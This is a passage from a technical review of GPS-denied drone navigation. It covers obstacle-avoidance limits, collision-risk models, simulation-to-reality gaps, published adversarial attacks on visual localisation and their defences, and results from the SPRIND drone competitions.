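to stop. Suppose it detects obstacles from 6 metres away, reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 5 metres per second squared, which a quadcopter can do by tilting back about 27 degrees. At 5 metres per second it stops within 3.5 metres. At 10 metres per second it needs 12 metres, so it would hit an obstacle 6 metres away at 7.7 metres per second.

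This drone can stop in time at speeds up to 6.8 metres per second. Halving the delay raises that limit only to 7.3, while doubling the detection range raises it to 10.

Swerving around a narrow obstacle takes less room than stopping. Loquercio and colleagues calculate the highest speed at which a drone can still avoid a pole as

$$v_{\max}=\frac{s}{t_s+t_p+t_{\text{rot}}+t_{\text{side}}},$$

where $s$ is the detection range. The four times are the delay of the camera, the computing time, the time to roll to one side and the time to move sideways far enough at full thrust. For a pole 1.5 metres thick and a range of 6 metres, these are 0.066, 0.010, 0.125 and 0.243 seconds for the learned policy, which gives 13.5 metres per second. A mapping planner called FastPlanner needed 0.065 seconds of computing time instead of 0.010, which lowers the limit only to 12.0.

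In simulated tests with ten runs per speed, FastPlanner failed every run at 5 metres per second and above with noisy stereo depth. It needed two or three images to confirm an obstacle, and it often tried to stop when swerving would have been better. Its designers had demonstrated it only at speeds up to 3 metres per second, so the test is good evidence against using this planner at high speed but weaker evidence against planning in general.

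Results from newer conventional methods support this reading. *Geometric Model Predictive Path Integral for Agile UAV Control* (2025) reports that a controller without a learned policy had no failures at up to 11 metres per second in simulated forests. These forests were as dense as those in which the 2021 policy succeeded in only six of ten runs at 10 metres per second. However, the trunks were 60 centimetres thick, so the test is weak evidence about avoiding thin branches.

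### How the risk adds up in clutter

A simple model shows how reliable avoidance has to be. Suppose obstacles are scattered at random with a density of $D$ per square metre, and the drone flies straight for a distance $L$. It hits any obstacle whose centre lies in a strip of width $w$, the drone's width plus the obstacle's. The strip contains $DwL$ obstacles on average, and the chance that it contains none is

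$$P(\text{clear})=e^{-DwL}.$$

The densest forest that Loquercio and colleagues simulated had one tree per 25 square metres. With trunks 0.6 metres thick and a drone 0.4 metres wide, $w$ is 1 metre. A 40-metre path then has 1.6 trees in the way on average, and a drone that does not steer gets through 20% of the time. Over 125 metres, the average number of trees in the way, $DwL$, rises to 5, and the chance of getting through falls to 0.7%.

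Now let the drone steer, and let $q$ be the probability that it fails to avoid an obstacle in its way. The chance of surviving becomes

$$P(\text{survive})=e^{-qDwL}.$$

With $DwL=5$ and $q=0.01$, the probability of a flight without a crash is 95%, so a drone that avoids 99 out of 100 obstacles still crashes on about one flight in 20. To crash on only one flight in 1,000, it must hit no more than one obstacle in 5,000.

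The model assumes that obstacles are placed independently and that the drone's failures are also independent. Loquercio and colleagues cite a finding that only about 30% of Finnish forests fit such a random pattern. In a plantation, a straight path may run between two rows and hit no trees, or it may hit one tree after another.

Failures also depend on each other, because swerving around one tree can leave the drone too close to the next. In the 2021 simulations at 10 metres per second, nine of ten runs succeeded with one tree per 49 square metres, and six of ten runs succeeded with one tree per 25 square metres. The formula gives a $q$ of 0.13 for the sparser forest and 0.32 for the denser one. The increase is consistent with each tree being harder to avoid when trees are crowded, but ten runs per density are too few to be sure.

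Light can affect a whole flight. Suppose $q$ is zero on nine days out of ten and 0.1 on the tenth, when the sun is low. The average is still 0.01 and overall survival is still about 96%, but 39% of flights on the tenth day crash.

### Success rates by speed and density

Loquercio and colleagues tested their 2021 policy in 56 real flights. In forests and on snowy slopes, it never crashed at 3 or 5 metres per second, and it succeeded in eight of ten flights at 7 metres per second and 60% of flights at 10. Both failures at 7 metres per second happened because the drone was turning so fast that obstacles entered the camera's view late. The drone did not crash in any of the 19 flights among buildings, wreckage and other human-made obstacles, which were flown at 3 to 7 metres per second.

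Zhang, Hu and colleagues flew their 2024 policy through a forest at a top speed of 20 metres per second. In a more controlled test, they made ten flights at each of three target speeds, 4, 7 and 10 metres per second. A version that used no odometry completed all 30 flights, while one that took its velocity from visual-inertial odometry crashed more often, especially at higher speeds. This is encouraging for a jammed drone because losing odometry need not lead to a collision, although the drone would still need some position estimate to reach its destination.

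Zhang, Lei and colleagues compared five methods on simulated courses 64 metres long, flying each method 160 times at each speed. A flight succeeded if the drone reached the goal without colliding with anything.

| Method | 3 m/s | 5 m/s | 7 m/s | 9 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Lei and colleagues, reinforcement learning with filter | 96.9% | 96.3% | 73.8% | 56.9% |
| Zhang, Hu and colleagues, differentiable simulation | 70.6% | 55.6% | 57.5% | 51.3% |
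| YOPO, learned choice among short paths | 26.9% | 21.3% | 10.6% | 6.9% |
| NavRL, reinforcement learning | 43.1% | 5.0% | 3.1% | 0% |
| EGO-Planner, mapping and planning | 70.6% | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |

Policies tend to do worse on other researchers' courses than on their own, and the best result in the table comes from the only method whose designers chose the course. *Learning vision-based agile flight via differentiable physics* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a 90% success rate for its policy, well above the 51 to 71% in the table. The 2021 policy succeeded in eight of ten runs at 10 metres per second through its designers' simulated city, but Zhang, Hu and colleagues report very low success rates for it in a different one. Some of the gap is due to distribution shift, and some may arise because other researchers tune a method less carefully than its designers would.

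Zhang, Lei and colleagues flew a drone through a real 15-metre indoor course ten times at each combination of three speeds and four levels of clutter. Their reported failures total four in 120 flights, three of them at 7 metres per second. The drone therefore succeeded in 37 of 40 flights at that speed, or 92.5%, compared with 73.8% in simulation. However, the simulated course was more than four times as long. At the simulated failure rate per metre, a drone would complete 15 metres 93% of the time. The match may be partly luck because the obstacles differed, but it shows why a success rate is hard to interpret without the length of the course.

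Real forests are often much denser than simulated ones. A simulated forest with one tree per 25 square metres has 400 per hectare. In *Deep Learning-based Robust Autonomous Navigation of Aerial Robots in Dense Forests*, Del Col, Karjalainen and colleagues (2025) cite a classification in which anything below 700 counts as easy, and they flew in forests near Helsinki with up to 2,220 trees per hectare. If the trunks there are 15 centimetres thick on average, a 60-metre path has about seven in the way, and a drone that did not steer would get through about once in 1,500 flights.

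Their system, DeFoP, uses a network to estimate the collision risk of 256 possible movements, then chooses a low-risk one that leads towards the goal. The table compares DeFoP with the earlier network it builds on and with the lidar-based mapping and planning system from Karhunen and colleagues (2025), *Field evaluation and optimization of a lightweight autonomous lidar-based UAV system*.

| System | Forest | Target speed | Successful flights |
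|---|---|---|---|
| DeFoP | 1,040 trees per hectare | 1 m/s | 15 of 15 |
| DeFoP | 2,220 trees per hectare | 1 m/s | 15 of 15 |
| DeFoP | 2,000 trees per hectare, many thin branches | 1 m/s | 12 of 15 |
| Earlier network | 2,220 trees per hectare | 1 m/s | 5 of 15 |
| Lidar system | 2,220 trees per hectare | 1 m/s | 15 of 15 |
| Lidar system | 2,220 trees per hectare | 2 m/s | 5 of 15 |

At walking pace, the learned system and the lidar planner did equally well in the same forest. When the target speed doubled, the lidar planner's success rate fell by two thirds. DeFoP failed only in the forest with many thin branches, which had slightly fewer trees per hectare than the densest forest, so tree density doesn't fully measure difficulty.

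### Thin branches, glass and dead ends

Thin branches are hard to detect from a safe distance. A depth camera with 640 pixels across a 90-degree view covers about 1.6 centimetres per pixel at 5 metres, so a twig 5 millimetres thick fills a third of a pixel. It fills a whole pixel only within about 1.6 metres. With the braking figures above, a drone needs 0.3 metres to stop from 1 metre per second but 3.5 metres from 5 metres per second, so the faster drone may detect the twig too late.

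Del Col and colleagues fill in missing depth pixels around obstacles closer than 2 metres and train their network to preserve thin structures. They add a separate geometric check that blocks movements towards nearby obstacles, because the network sometimes proposes unsafe ones. They describe this check as a formal guarantee of safety, but it uses the same depth image, so it cannot block a movement towards a branch that the camera missed.

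Wires are as thin as twigs, and horizontal ones are also hard for a stereo camera to locate. The camera's two lenses usually sit side by side, and a horizontal wire looks the same all along its length, so the software cannot match points on it between the two images. With glass, the camera may measure the distance to a reflection or to the room behind the pane instead of to the pane itself. Glare can wash out part of one image so that it no longer matches the other. None of these studies gives a separate failure rate for wires, glass or glare.

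Leaves disrupt flights even when hitting them would do little harm. When wind moves a branch, a map may keep the old position of its leaves and show a gap as blocked. Karhunen and colleagues counted nine abrupt manoeuvres to avoid leaves in their 15 flights at 1 metre per second. At the higher speed, each successful flight included one to eight emergency stops.

Moving obstacles can approach from outside the camera's view. Zhang, Lei and colleagues trained their policy only among stationary obstacles, and it succeeded in 64 of 100 simulated flights among many moving ones. It also passed all ten real tests, but these had a single obstacle moving at 0.5 metres per second.

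In a dead end, a policy without a map may have no record of the way out. DeFoP stops and rotates until it finds a clear direction. In one set of tests, the full system of Zhang, Lei and colleagues had a success rate of 88.8% at 3 metres per second and 100% at 5. They think the slower drone was more likely to get stuck. A success rate does not distinguish between a drone that crashes and one that hovers in front of a thicket until its battery runs low.

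### The gap between simulation and reality

These policies use depth images because simulated depth resembles real depth more closely than simulated colour resembles real colour. Loquercio and colleagues computed depth from pairs of simulated camera images, so that their training data had the same gaps and noise as depth from a real stereo camera.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that a network given more detailed depth images performed better in training but worse in testing, probably because it relied on details that noisy images do not reproduce. However, to shrink an image, their software first keeps only 32 columns of pixels, so it can miss a vertical twig a few pixels wide that falls between them.

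A real drone also responds to commands differently from a simulated one. Zhang, Hu and colleagues treated the drone as a single point, but they measured the real drone's control delay and air resistance and built both into the simulator. Above 9 metres per second, air resistance alone slowed their drone by more than 5 metres per second squared. They varied the air resistance during training so that the policy would tolerate measurement errors.

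*Simple but Stable, Fast and Safe* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that policies trained with a point model can still learn manoeuvres that a real quadcopter cannot follow, because a quadcopter has to tilt before it can accelerate sideways. Li, Wang and colleagues simulated the drone's full motion and trained a policy that directly commands thrust and rotation rates, which reached 7.5 metres per second in a dense forest. A policy trained with the simpler point model reached 20 metres per second in another forest, so a more realistic simulation does not by itself allow faster flight.

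Training scenes may also lack the shapes that a drone encounters in use. *Rendering-Free Event Frame Simulation for Fast Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Robot Navigation* (2026) tested a policy for an event camera, which records changes in brightness instead of full images. The policy succeeded in five of five, five of six and four of six flights on three lab courses. It did well among poles but less well among plants, screens and block towers. Both crashes on the densest course happened in tight clusters of obstacles.

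### Purdue's forest video

In October 2026, Aniket Bera, a computer scientist at Purdue University, posted a 44-second video of a drone following a person through a forest without GPS or a stored map. According to TechSpot's *Watch this autonomous drone chase a person through a forest without GPS* (2026), Bera wrote that the team had built every layer of the drone from scratch. But in the video, the motion planner is labeled SUPER and another component FAST-LIO, both open-source projects from the University of Hong Kong.

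The university's own announcement (HKU, 2025) describes SUPER as a small drone for fast flight through complex surroundings. It navigates by lidar and, according to TechSpot, has flown at more than 20 metres per second. If the labels are accurate, the Purdue video is better evidence for lidar-based planning than for learned avoidance from camera images. The lab's publications page listed no paper on the forest flights when TechSpot's article appeared.

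The video shows that the drone can complete such a flight, but not how often it does, because the number of attempts isn't given. A drone that crashes on half its flights has a 97% chance of at least one success in five tries, and the team needs only one for a video. Viewers also cannot tell whether the team chose an easy route, how dense the forest was outside the frame, or whether a pilot stood ready to take over.

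## Deliberate attacks on visual navigation

Failure rates from ordinary flights do not predict how often a deliberate attack would succeed. Snow falls regardless of its effect on a drone, but an attacker can look for the place, moment and pattern that confuse the drone most. An attack on visual navigation is also more likely when a drone's GPS is jammed, since the jamming may itself be deliberate.

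### What an attacker can reach

An attacker can interfere at several points between the ground and the position estimate.

| Point of access | What it permits | General defences |
|---|---|---|
| The scene | Printed patterns, decoys or covers in the camera's view | Evidence from a wide area and several images |
| Light entering the camera | Dazzling the sensor or projecting false patterns | Other sensors, checks for abnormal exposure |
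| Onboard data | Changing images or descriptors after the camera has recorded them | Secure software, authenticated data links |
| Stored map | Reading it to plan an attack, or altering it to shift the fixes | Encryption, read-only storage, digital signatures |

An attacker can change the scene without access to the drone, but has to know roughly where it will fly. Any pattern placed in the scene must also work from the drone's height and viewing angle. A spoofed satellite signal can affect every receiver in range, while a decoy on a roof affects only drones that see it.

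An attacker's knowledge of the network matters as much as access. A white-box attacker knows the network's design and weights and can calculate the most damaging change. Without that knowledge, a black-box attacker has to experiment or practise on a similar network. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, point out that an attacker can gain white-box knowledge if the network comes from open-source software, or by reverse-engineering a copy. An attacker could get such a copy from a crashed drone.

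### Tampering with place recognition

Malone, Claxton and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation*, tested four kinds of tampering on three descriptor networks. They overwrote part of the camera image's descriptor with one of the following:

- a single random value
- many different random values
- values from an earlier camera image
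- values from an image in the stored map

Scattering the changes instead of putting them in one block made little difference. None of these attacks requires knowledge of the network, but the last requires read access to the map.

Overwriting 40% of the descriptor with random values did little harm. Using values from earlier camera images did about as much harm or slightly more. Values from map images caused the largest errors on all three networks.

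Overwriting part of the camera image's descriptor does more harm when the new values come from a wrong map image than when they are random. Suppose the camera image has a similarity of 0.8 to the right map image and 0.3 to a wrong one, and the two map images have a similarity of 0.3 to each other. Overwriting half the descriptor with random values roughly halves both scores, to 0.4 and 0.15, so the right image still ranks first. If the new values come from the wrong map image, the scores become about 0.55 and 0.65, and the wrong image ranks first. If only 40% of the descriptor is replaced this way, the right image still ranks first, by 0.60 to 0.58. This fits the experiment, in which errors rose sharply once the altered share reached 40 to 50%.

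Attacks with map values did more damage in an office than on a university campus, probably because the office corridors already looked alike.

Malone and colleagues made all these changes digitally, after the network had computed the descriptor, so their results do not show that an object in front of the camera could have the same effect. They cite earlier work on a highly textured patch that caused false loop closures in ORB-SLAM and can be used digitally or physically.

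In a separate test, researchers made subtle changes to 3,876 images from a drive through Oxford. They calculated the changes using one network, MixVPR, and tested three other networks on the same altered images. A network's first choice counted as correct if it was within 3 metres of where the image was taken.

| Network | Correct, original images | Correct, altered images | Mean error, original | Mean error, altered |
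|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixVPR | 86.2% | 24.5% | 2.9 m | 353.5 m |
| NetVLAD | 68.0% | 45.6% | 103.6 m | 338.6 m |
| AP-GeM | 71.1% | 60.2% | 50.8 m | 118.0 m |
| SALAD | 84.8% | 67.9% | 1.8 m | 2.4 m |

The attack worked best on the network it was designed for. It caused SALAD to make many more mistakes, but the wrong matches were off by an average of at most about 8 metres. These results may overstate the threat, because the researchers calculated the changes using the true positions, which a real attacker might not know.

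### How accurate an attack detector must be

Malone and colleagues also tested whether an attack detector would help, by simulating detectors that flagged attacked and clean images at chosen rates.

The robot could travel fast or slowly. In each zone of the route, the attacker altered 10% of images at the safer speed and 70% at the other. After ten alarms, the robot tried both speeds for ten images each and continued at the one with fewer alarms. Speed here stands for any choice that changes the robot's exposure to attack, such as its route or sensors. The table gives mean position errors on the campus over 100 randomised runs.

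| Attacked images flagged | Clean images flagged | AP-GeM | NetVLAD | SALAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | – | 1.03 m | 1.44 m | 0.65 m |
| 50% | 50% | 1.01 m | 1.41 m | 0.67 m |
| 60% | 40% | 0.73 m | 1.01 m | 0.52 m |
| 75% | 25% | 0.49 m | 0.57 m | 0.38 m |
| 95% | 5% | 0.35 m | 0.35 m | 0.29 m |

A detector that flagged 75% of attacked images and 25% of clean ones roughly halved the mean error. But the largest error, which matters more than the mean for a drone near buildings, stayed at about 80 metres even with the best detector. One missed attack can cause a large error, and a detector that catches 75% of attacks has a 94% chance of missing at least one of ten attacks.

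The experiment also favours weak detectors because attacks were common. Without a detector, the attacker altered about 40% of images. At that rate, two thirds of the alarms from the 75% detector would be correct. If an attacker altered only one image in 1,000, about one alarm in 330 would be correct, and the detector would wrongly flag a quarter of the good images for almost no benefit.

In addition, the robot always had a safer speed to switch to. Each simulated detection was independent of the last, but a real detector that misses a pattern in one image will probably miss it in the next.

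### Perturbations inside the onboard software

Li and Shang (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Robot Localization Systems via Deep Feature Perturbation*, attacked systems that compress their descriptors to save memory. Such a system may cut a descriptor of 4,096 numbers into eight pieces and replace each piece with the index of the closest entry in a list of 256, so the whole descriptor takes up 8 bytes. But a small change to a piece can make a different entry the closest, which changes the stored code abruptly.

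The attack assumes full knowledge of the network and the lists. On street photographs of Pittsburgh, it reduced one network's Recall@1 from 87.5% to 54.8% with 64-bit codes and from 81.7% to 36.9% with 16-bit codes. A standard attack that did not target the compression reduced Recall@1 to 65.4% with 64-bit codes and 51.2% with 16-bit codes. Both attacks lowered recall less when the codes were longer.

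Li and Shang then tested the attack outdoors, with a ground robot on four routes and a drone on two. Both vehicles matched ten camera images per second against 500 stored ones. The researchers computed the perturbations beforehand and inserted them into the onboard software once per second. The position error, measured against GPS, was smallest without an attack and largest under the strongest version. The errors appear in charts but not in the text, so the direction of the change is clearer than its size.

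The test shows that small changes to the data can mislead a real robot, but not that an outsider could make those changes. An attacker must already control part of the software between the camera and the position estimate to insert them. Someone with that access could often replace the whole image or falsify the position directly. The attack is more plausible for someone who has compromised only the camera module.

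The paper also does not describe a filter that compares the matches with odometry. With one perturbed image and nine clean ones each second, such a filter might reject many of the false matches.

### Printed patches seen from the air

A printed adversarial patch has to work despite the printer's limited colours, changing light and a distant camera. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) examined how much of a patch's effect remains under these conditions. The patches target a network that detects cars from above, not one that determines the drone's position.

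The researchers optimised patches on a computer for a car's roof, for strips around the car, and for strips along its left and right sides only. For comparison, they list results with printed patches, which they credit to Du and colleagues, using images taken from about 40 metres above a street and 60 metres above a car park. The table shows how far each patch reduced the network's confidence that a car was present.

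| Patch | Digital images | Printed, street | Printed, car park |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 72.6% | 66–80% | 25–79% |
| Strips around the car | 85.5% | 25–57% | – |
| Strips on the left and right only | 67.4% | – | – |
| Random pattern on the roof | 29.1% | – | – |

The strips around the car were the most effective digital attack but lost between a third and 70% of their effect when printed. A small error in placing them changes how they line up with the car, whereas a roof patch moves with it. The roof patch lost little or none of its effect in the street but about two thirds in one car park test. These comparisons are rough because the reduction was calculated differently in the digital and printed tests.

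The random pattern shows that part of the effect comes just from covering the car. The printed results that Woo and Lee list lack this control.

*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) reports that printed patches were "entirely ineffective" against overhead detectors in desert tests. Success on digital images therefore doesn't reliably predict whether a printed patch will work.

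Map matching is probably harder to attack with a patch, because it uses the whole image instead of one car. The roof patch measured 1.19 by 0.84 metres. It would fill about 770 of the 12 million pixels in a drone image taken from 100 metres up, with each pixel covering 3.6 centimetres of ground. Covering 40% of that image would take a patch of 6,200 square metres, nearly the size of a football pitch. From 10 metres up, it would take only 62 square metres. A carefully designed pattern might need to cover much less than 40%. There seems to be no published test of printed patches against a drone's map matching.

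### Randomised smoothing

A defence that stops known attacks may fail against a new one. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the result.

One such method is randomised smoothing. The software makes many copies of the camera image, adds different random noise to each, and runs the network on all of them. It then returns the most frequent answer, such as a particular map tile. A small change to the original image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it can change the probability of each answer only by a limited amount.

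Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise, $p_A$ a lower bound on the probability of the most frequent answer and $p_B$ an upper bound on that of any other. The answer cannot change as long as the total change to the image is smaller than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\bigr),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The total change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values.

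Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, $\sigma$ is 0.25, $p_A$ is 0.9 and $p_B$ is 0.1. The inverse-normal values are 1.28 and −1.28, so $R$ is 0.32. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If an attacker changes every value by the same amount, the guarantee covers changes of up to about 0.0008 per value, or a fifth of one brightness step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Even with $p_A$ at 0.999 and $p_B$ at 0.001, $R$ is only 0.77. Stronger noise can increase $R$, but it also hides details that the network needs.

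The method is also slow. If the network takes 10 milliseconds per image, processing 10,000 noisy copies one after another takes 100 seconds. Because the software estimates the probabilities from a sample, the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence. The guarantee is only that the answer stays the same, so an incorrect position fix can also be certified.

### Formal verification of pose estimators

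Formal verification calculates bounds on a network's possible outputs for a given set of inputs. For example, if a single unit computes $\max(0, 2a-b)$, where $a$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and $b$ between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. A verifier repeats such calculations through all the layers.

The bounds can become too wide because the calculation does not fully account for how values depend on each other. If $x$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, $x-x$ is always zero, but treating the two terms separately gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. A proof of robustness is therefore reliable, but the lack of a proof does not mean the network would fail.

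In *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2024) applied this to a complete pose estimator. A network finds 23 known points on a parked aircraft, and the Perspective-n-Point calculation turns them into a pose. The researchers calculated how far each point could move in the image without exceeding the tolerated pose error, then checked whether the network kept every point within those limits.

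Luo and Liu (2026) improved the method in *From Decoupled to Coupled* by checking all the points together. The table covers cases where a person, vehicle or similar object appeared in the picture. It shows how many passed a test with 100 random images and how many the verifier could prove.

| Tolerated error (rotation; position along three axes) | Beside the aircraft: tested | Proved | Overlapping the aircraft: tested | Proved |
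|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10°; 4, 4 and 20 m | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.4% |
| 5°; 2, 2 and 10 m | 100% | 99.0% | 100% | 93.3% |
| 2°; 0.8, 0.8 and 4 m | 100% | 71.6% | 96.3% | 64.2% |
| 1°; 0.4, 0.4 and 2 m | 88.7% | 10.3% | 76.3% | 6.2% |

At the strictest tolerance, the true share of robust cases could be anywhere between the proved and tested rates. Using up to four pictures with overlapping objects reduced the proved share to 51.6% even at the loosest tolerance. The network was also small, with 64-by-64-pixel inputs and about 657,000 parameters, while networks for map matching often have many millions.

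The proofs cover blends of the original picture and the altered ones, such as a picture with a half-transparent person at a chosen spot. They don't cover a person standing somewhere else. The brightness proofs cover changes of at most two steps out of 255.

In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) instead tried to prove that networks are robust to camera movement, assuming a flat scene. For a network that judges whether a runway is visible, they could prove this for 16% of test images when the camera could shift by up to 10 centimetres, and for 1% when it could rotate by up to 1 degree. The network had not been trained for robustness, so one that had might do better. But a drone matching its view to a map has to cope with far larger changes.

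In *Perception with Guarantees*, Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff (2026) calculate the pose from the known shape of a target, such as runway markings. They divide the possible poses into boxes and compute in advance where the target could appear in the image for each box. In use, the software discards the boxes that do not match the image and narrows down the rest. The remaining region must contain the true pose, provided the assumptions hold.

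In a test with 138 real images of a road-vehicle sign, the region always contained the true pose. After noise removal, it filled an average of 1.2% of the space searched. Because that space has six dimensions, a region that shrank equally in all of them would still span almost half of each range, or about half a metre in each direction for a camera 0.5 to 1.5 metres away.

### Snow, decoys and large patches

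These proofs cover changes far smaller than many that a drone might meet. In the smoothing example, the guarantee covered a total change of up to 0.32. A patch of 20 by 20 pixels that changes each colour value by 0.5 produces a total change of 17, or 54 times the limit. Snow that changes half the image by the same amount per colour value produces a total change of 137, more than 400 times the limit.

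Raising the limit does not solve this. Two photographs of unrelated places that typically differ by 0.3 per colour value are only about 116 apart, so a limit of 137 would require the network to give the same answer for both places, which would make it useless. Luo and colleagues also note that weather and lighting change many pixels together, so independent changes to pixels do not describe them. A useful proof needs a model of snow, including where it settles and what it hides.

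A decoy causes a different problem because the camera may record it perfectly. A half-size copy of a sign produces the same image from half the distance, so a system that assumes the sign is full-size would certify a pose at twice the true distance. Checking whether the image points agree would not reveal the copy, because they would agree. The drone would need other evidence, such as a second landmark or a measured distance. Ladner and colleagues name manipulation of the target as a limitation of their method.

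## Results from flights without satellite navigation

On a real flight, odometry, map matching and obstacle avoidance must all work at the same time, and a fault in one can disrupt the others. Most of the results so far, including those from the flights over Denver, concern only one of these parts. Results for whole aircraft are scarcer and come from competitions, company demonstrations, military trials and the war in Ukraine.

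### The SPRIN-D challenge

Germany's Federal Agency for Disruptive Innovation (SPRIND) held a public test of complete systems in September 2024. According to its *PIONEERS OF THE SKIES* (2024), nine teams came to a disused airbase at Erding in Bavaria to fly a 9-kilometre course without GPS or manual control. The course had 27 waypoints, with a package to pick up at the last one. There was rain and strong wind on the first days, and the organisers added smoke, fog and water.

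The winning team describes the rules in *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients*. Each drone had to weigh less than 25 kilograms and stay within 25 metres of the ground, on a route past buildings, across open fields and through woodland. Teams received the waypoints on a printed map 30 minutes before the start. The map was accurate only to about 20 metres, so a drone had to fly to roughly the right place and then look for a red flag on a one-metre pole. Teams could use public map data but were not allowed to survey the area beforehand. On the final day, each team had two hours.

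Only three of the nine teams flew autonomously for more than 100 metres. Two of them drifted so badly that they reached no more than two waypoints. The winner, a team from the Czech Technical University in Prague and its spin-off Fly4Future, was the only one to fly more than a kilometre at a stretch. Its longest flight was 1,371 metres.

For most teams, the hardest part was getting reliable odometry on board. Some teams matched their camera images to colour satellite images, which was highly unreliable at that height. The winners give no figures for this, but it fits the earlier results for low flight. At 25 metres, a camera pointed straight down with an 84-degree field of view covers only about 36 by 27 metres of ground.

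### Matching heights instead of colours

The winning drone used lidar to compare the heights around it with a map prepared in advance. Its software kept a 3D map of up to 60 by 60 metres around the drone, took the highest point in each square metre, and marked the cells where the height changed by more than 5 metres. These cells outlined buildings and tall trees but left out cars, fences and bushes. The team had made a similar edge map of the whole area from Bavaria's public lidar survey.

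Changes in height are more useful here than the heights themselves because the drone's altitude reading is noisy. A wrong altitude shifts every height by the same amount, so the differences stay the same.

The software slides the drone's edge map across the stored one and calculates a score at each position:

$$R(x,y)=\sum_{x',y'}\bigl(T(x',y')-\bar T\bigr)\bigl(I(x+x',y+y')-\bar I_{x,y}\bigr).$$

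$T$ is 1 in the drone's edge cells and 0 elsewhere, $I$ is the same for the stored map, and the bars denote averages over the patch. The score is the number of edge cells that coincide minus the number expected to coincide by chance. If each patch has 100 edge cells among its 3,600 cells, about 3 would coincide by chance, so a perfect match scores about 97 and a random position scores around zero.

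A particle filter combined these scores with the odometry. Lookalike places often split the particles into several groups, and the software took the centre of the largest as the drone's position. If the largest group was in the wrong place, the result would be a false fix.

The odometry combined data from one camera and an inertial sensor in a conventional filter. The only neural network that the team describes using during the competition was a flag detector, which found 11 of 13 flags. The drone's computer had no graphics processor, and the team considered learned map matching too computationally demanding for such hardware. The result is therefore good evidence for combining a camera with lidar and an accurate height map, but it gives little indication of how far a drone could get with cameras alone.

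### Errors and endings

The table shows all the flights the team reports. The first two were tests elsewhere, for which networks estimated obstacle heights from aerial photographs. Errors are root-mean-square errors, and the odometry already includes the compass.

| Area | Length | Odometry alone | With height matching | End of flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest and field (test) | 830 m | 8 m | 5 m | Test finished |
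| Forest and field (test) | 495 m | 36 m | 13 m | Test finished |
| Urban | 939 m | 31 m | 10 m | Test finished |
| Urban | 1,023 m | 27 m | 6 m | Software fault |
| Urban and field | 872 m | 14 m | 11 m | Low battery |
| Forest | 1,256 m | 53 m | 7 m | Hardware fault |
| Forest | 1,371 m | 8 m | 9 m | Low battery |
| Urban and field | 939 m | 9 m | 11 m | Low battery |

In the 495-metre test, the team deliberately gave the system a starting position 32 metres off. The error had fallen to about 4 metres by the end, after the drone had seen some trees.

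At Erding, height matching helped most on the flights where odometry drifted furthest. The team reports errors below 11 metres for height matching there, against up to 53 metres for odometry. On the last two flights odometry was slightly better, but only by 1 or 2 metres, which is less than the uncertainty in the true path. The team could not use satellite positioning, so it reconstructed each path by hand, correcting the drone's odometry at places it recognised in the camera and lidar recordings. The reconstructed paths are accurate to within about 5 metres. An improvement from 53 metres to 7 is far too large to come from this uncertainty, but the difference between 6 and 11 metres means little. Two of the flights are listed with the same length and the same duration to the second, so one of these entries may be a copying error.

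None of the flights ended because the drone lost its position. The team's table lists three flights of more than a kilometre. One ended with a low battery, one with a software fault and one with a hardware fault, although the team attributes the end of these flights to batteries. On one flight, a faulty Wi-Fi card restarted the onboard computer in the air.

Limited computing power also contributed to the battery problem. It kept the local map small, so the drone had to fly slowly and used up its battery before it had got far. On its longest flight, the drone averaged 1.4 metres per second. At that speed, the full course would take an hour and 47 minutes and at least seven batteries.

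Other faults spread in the same way. When the rubber-like mounts that shield the camera and inertial sensor from vibration failed, odometry drift rose sharply. The software also uses odometry to assemble the local height map, so heavy drift would distort the map used to correct it. The compass, which is used to align the height map with north, was off by up to 30 degrees in places. An error of 10 degrees moves an edge 30 metres from the drone by about 5 metres, or five cells. The team reports that the system could still correct the resulting drift where there were enough tall objects. Over open fields, it relied mostly on odometry.

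The winning team supplied all the distances and errors, as well as the description of how the other teams failed. SPRIND confirms the ranking and mentions malfunctions and crashes, but it has not published position errors. According to SPRIND's *PIONEERS OF THE SKY* (2024), the jury based the ranking partly on technological innovation and potential for real use, not only on navigation.

### The 2026 competition

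SPRIND repeated the competition with two missions, a parcel delivery and a search for an injured person. SPRIND's *WHEN DRONES DECIDE ON THEIR OWN* (2026) reports that 13 teams flew at Erding in January 2026 and seven qualified for the final. Beyond Vision, the Portuguese team that came second in 2024, was not among them.

HERMES, a team from the University of Klagenfurt, won the final in August. SPRIND's *DECISIONS FROM THE AIR* (2026) describes how the team's drone kept following a person in a blue shirt who hid, set off smoke flares and opened an umbrella. Following someone requires a position relative to that person, not a position on a map. The missions also required the drone to find its own way to an address or search area, but SPRIND reports neither errors nor success rates for that part. It does acknowledge that getting hardware and software to work together on the day was hard.

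### Jammertest 2025

The rules at Erding banned the use of satellite navigation, so no jamming was needed. At Jammertest, Norwegian authorities transmit real jamming and spoofing signals for a week each September on the island of Andøya. The 2025 event drew 360 participants from 120 organisations, according to heise online's *ESA tests GNSS resilience during jamming test in the Arctic* (2025).

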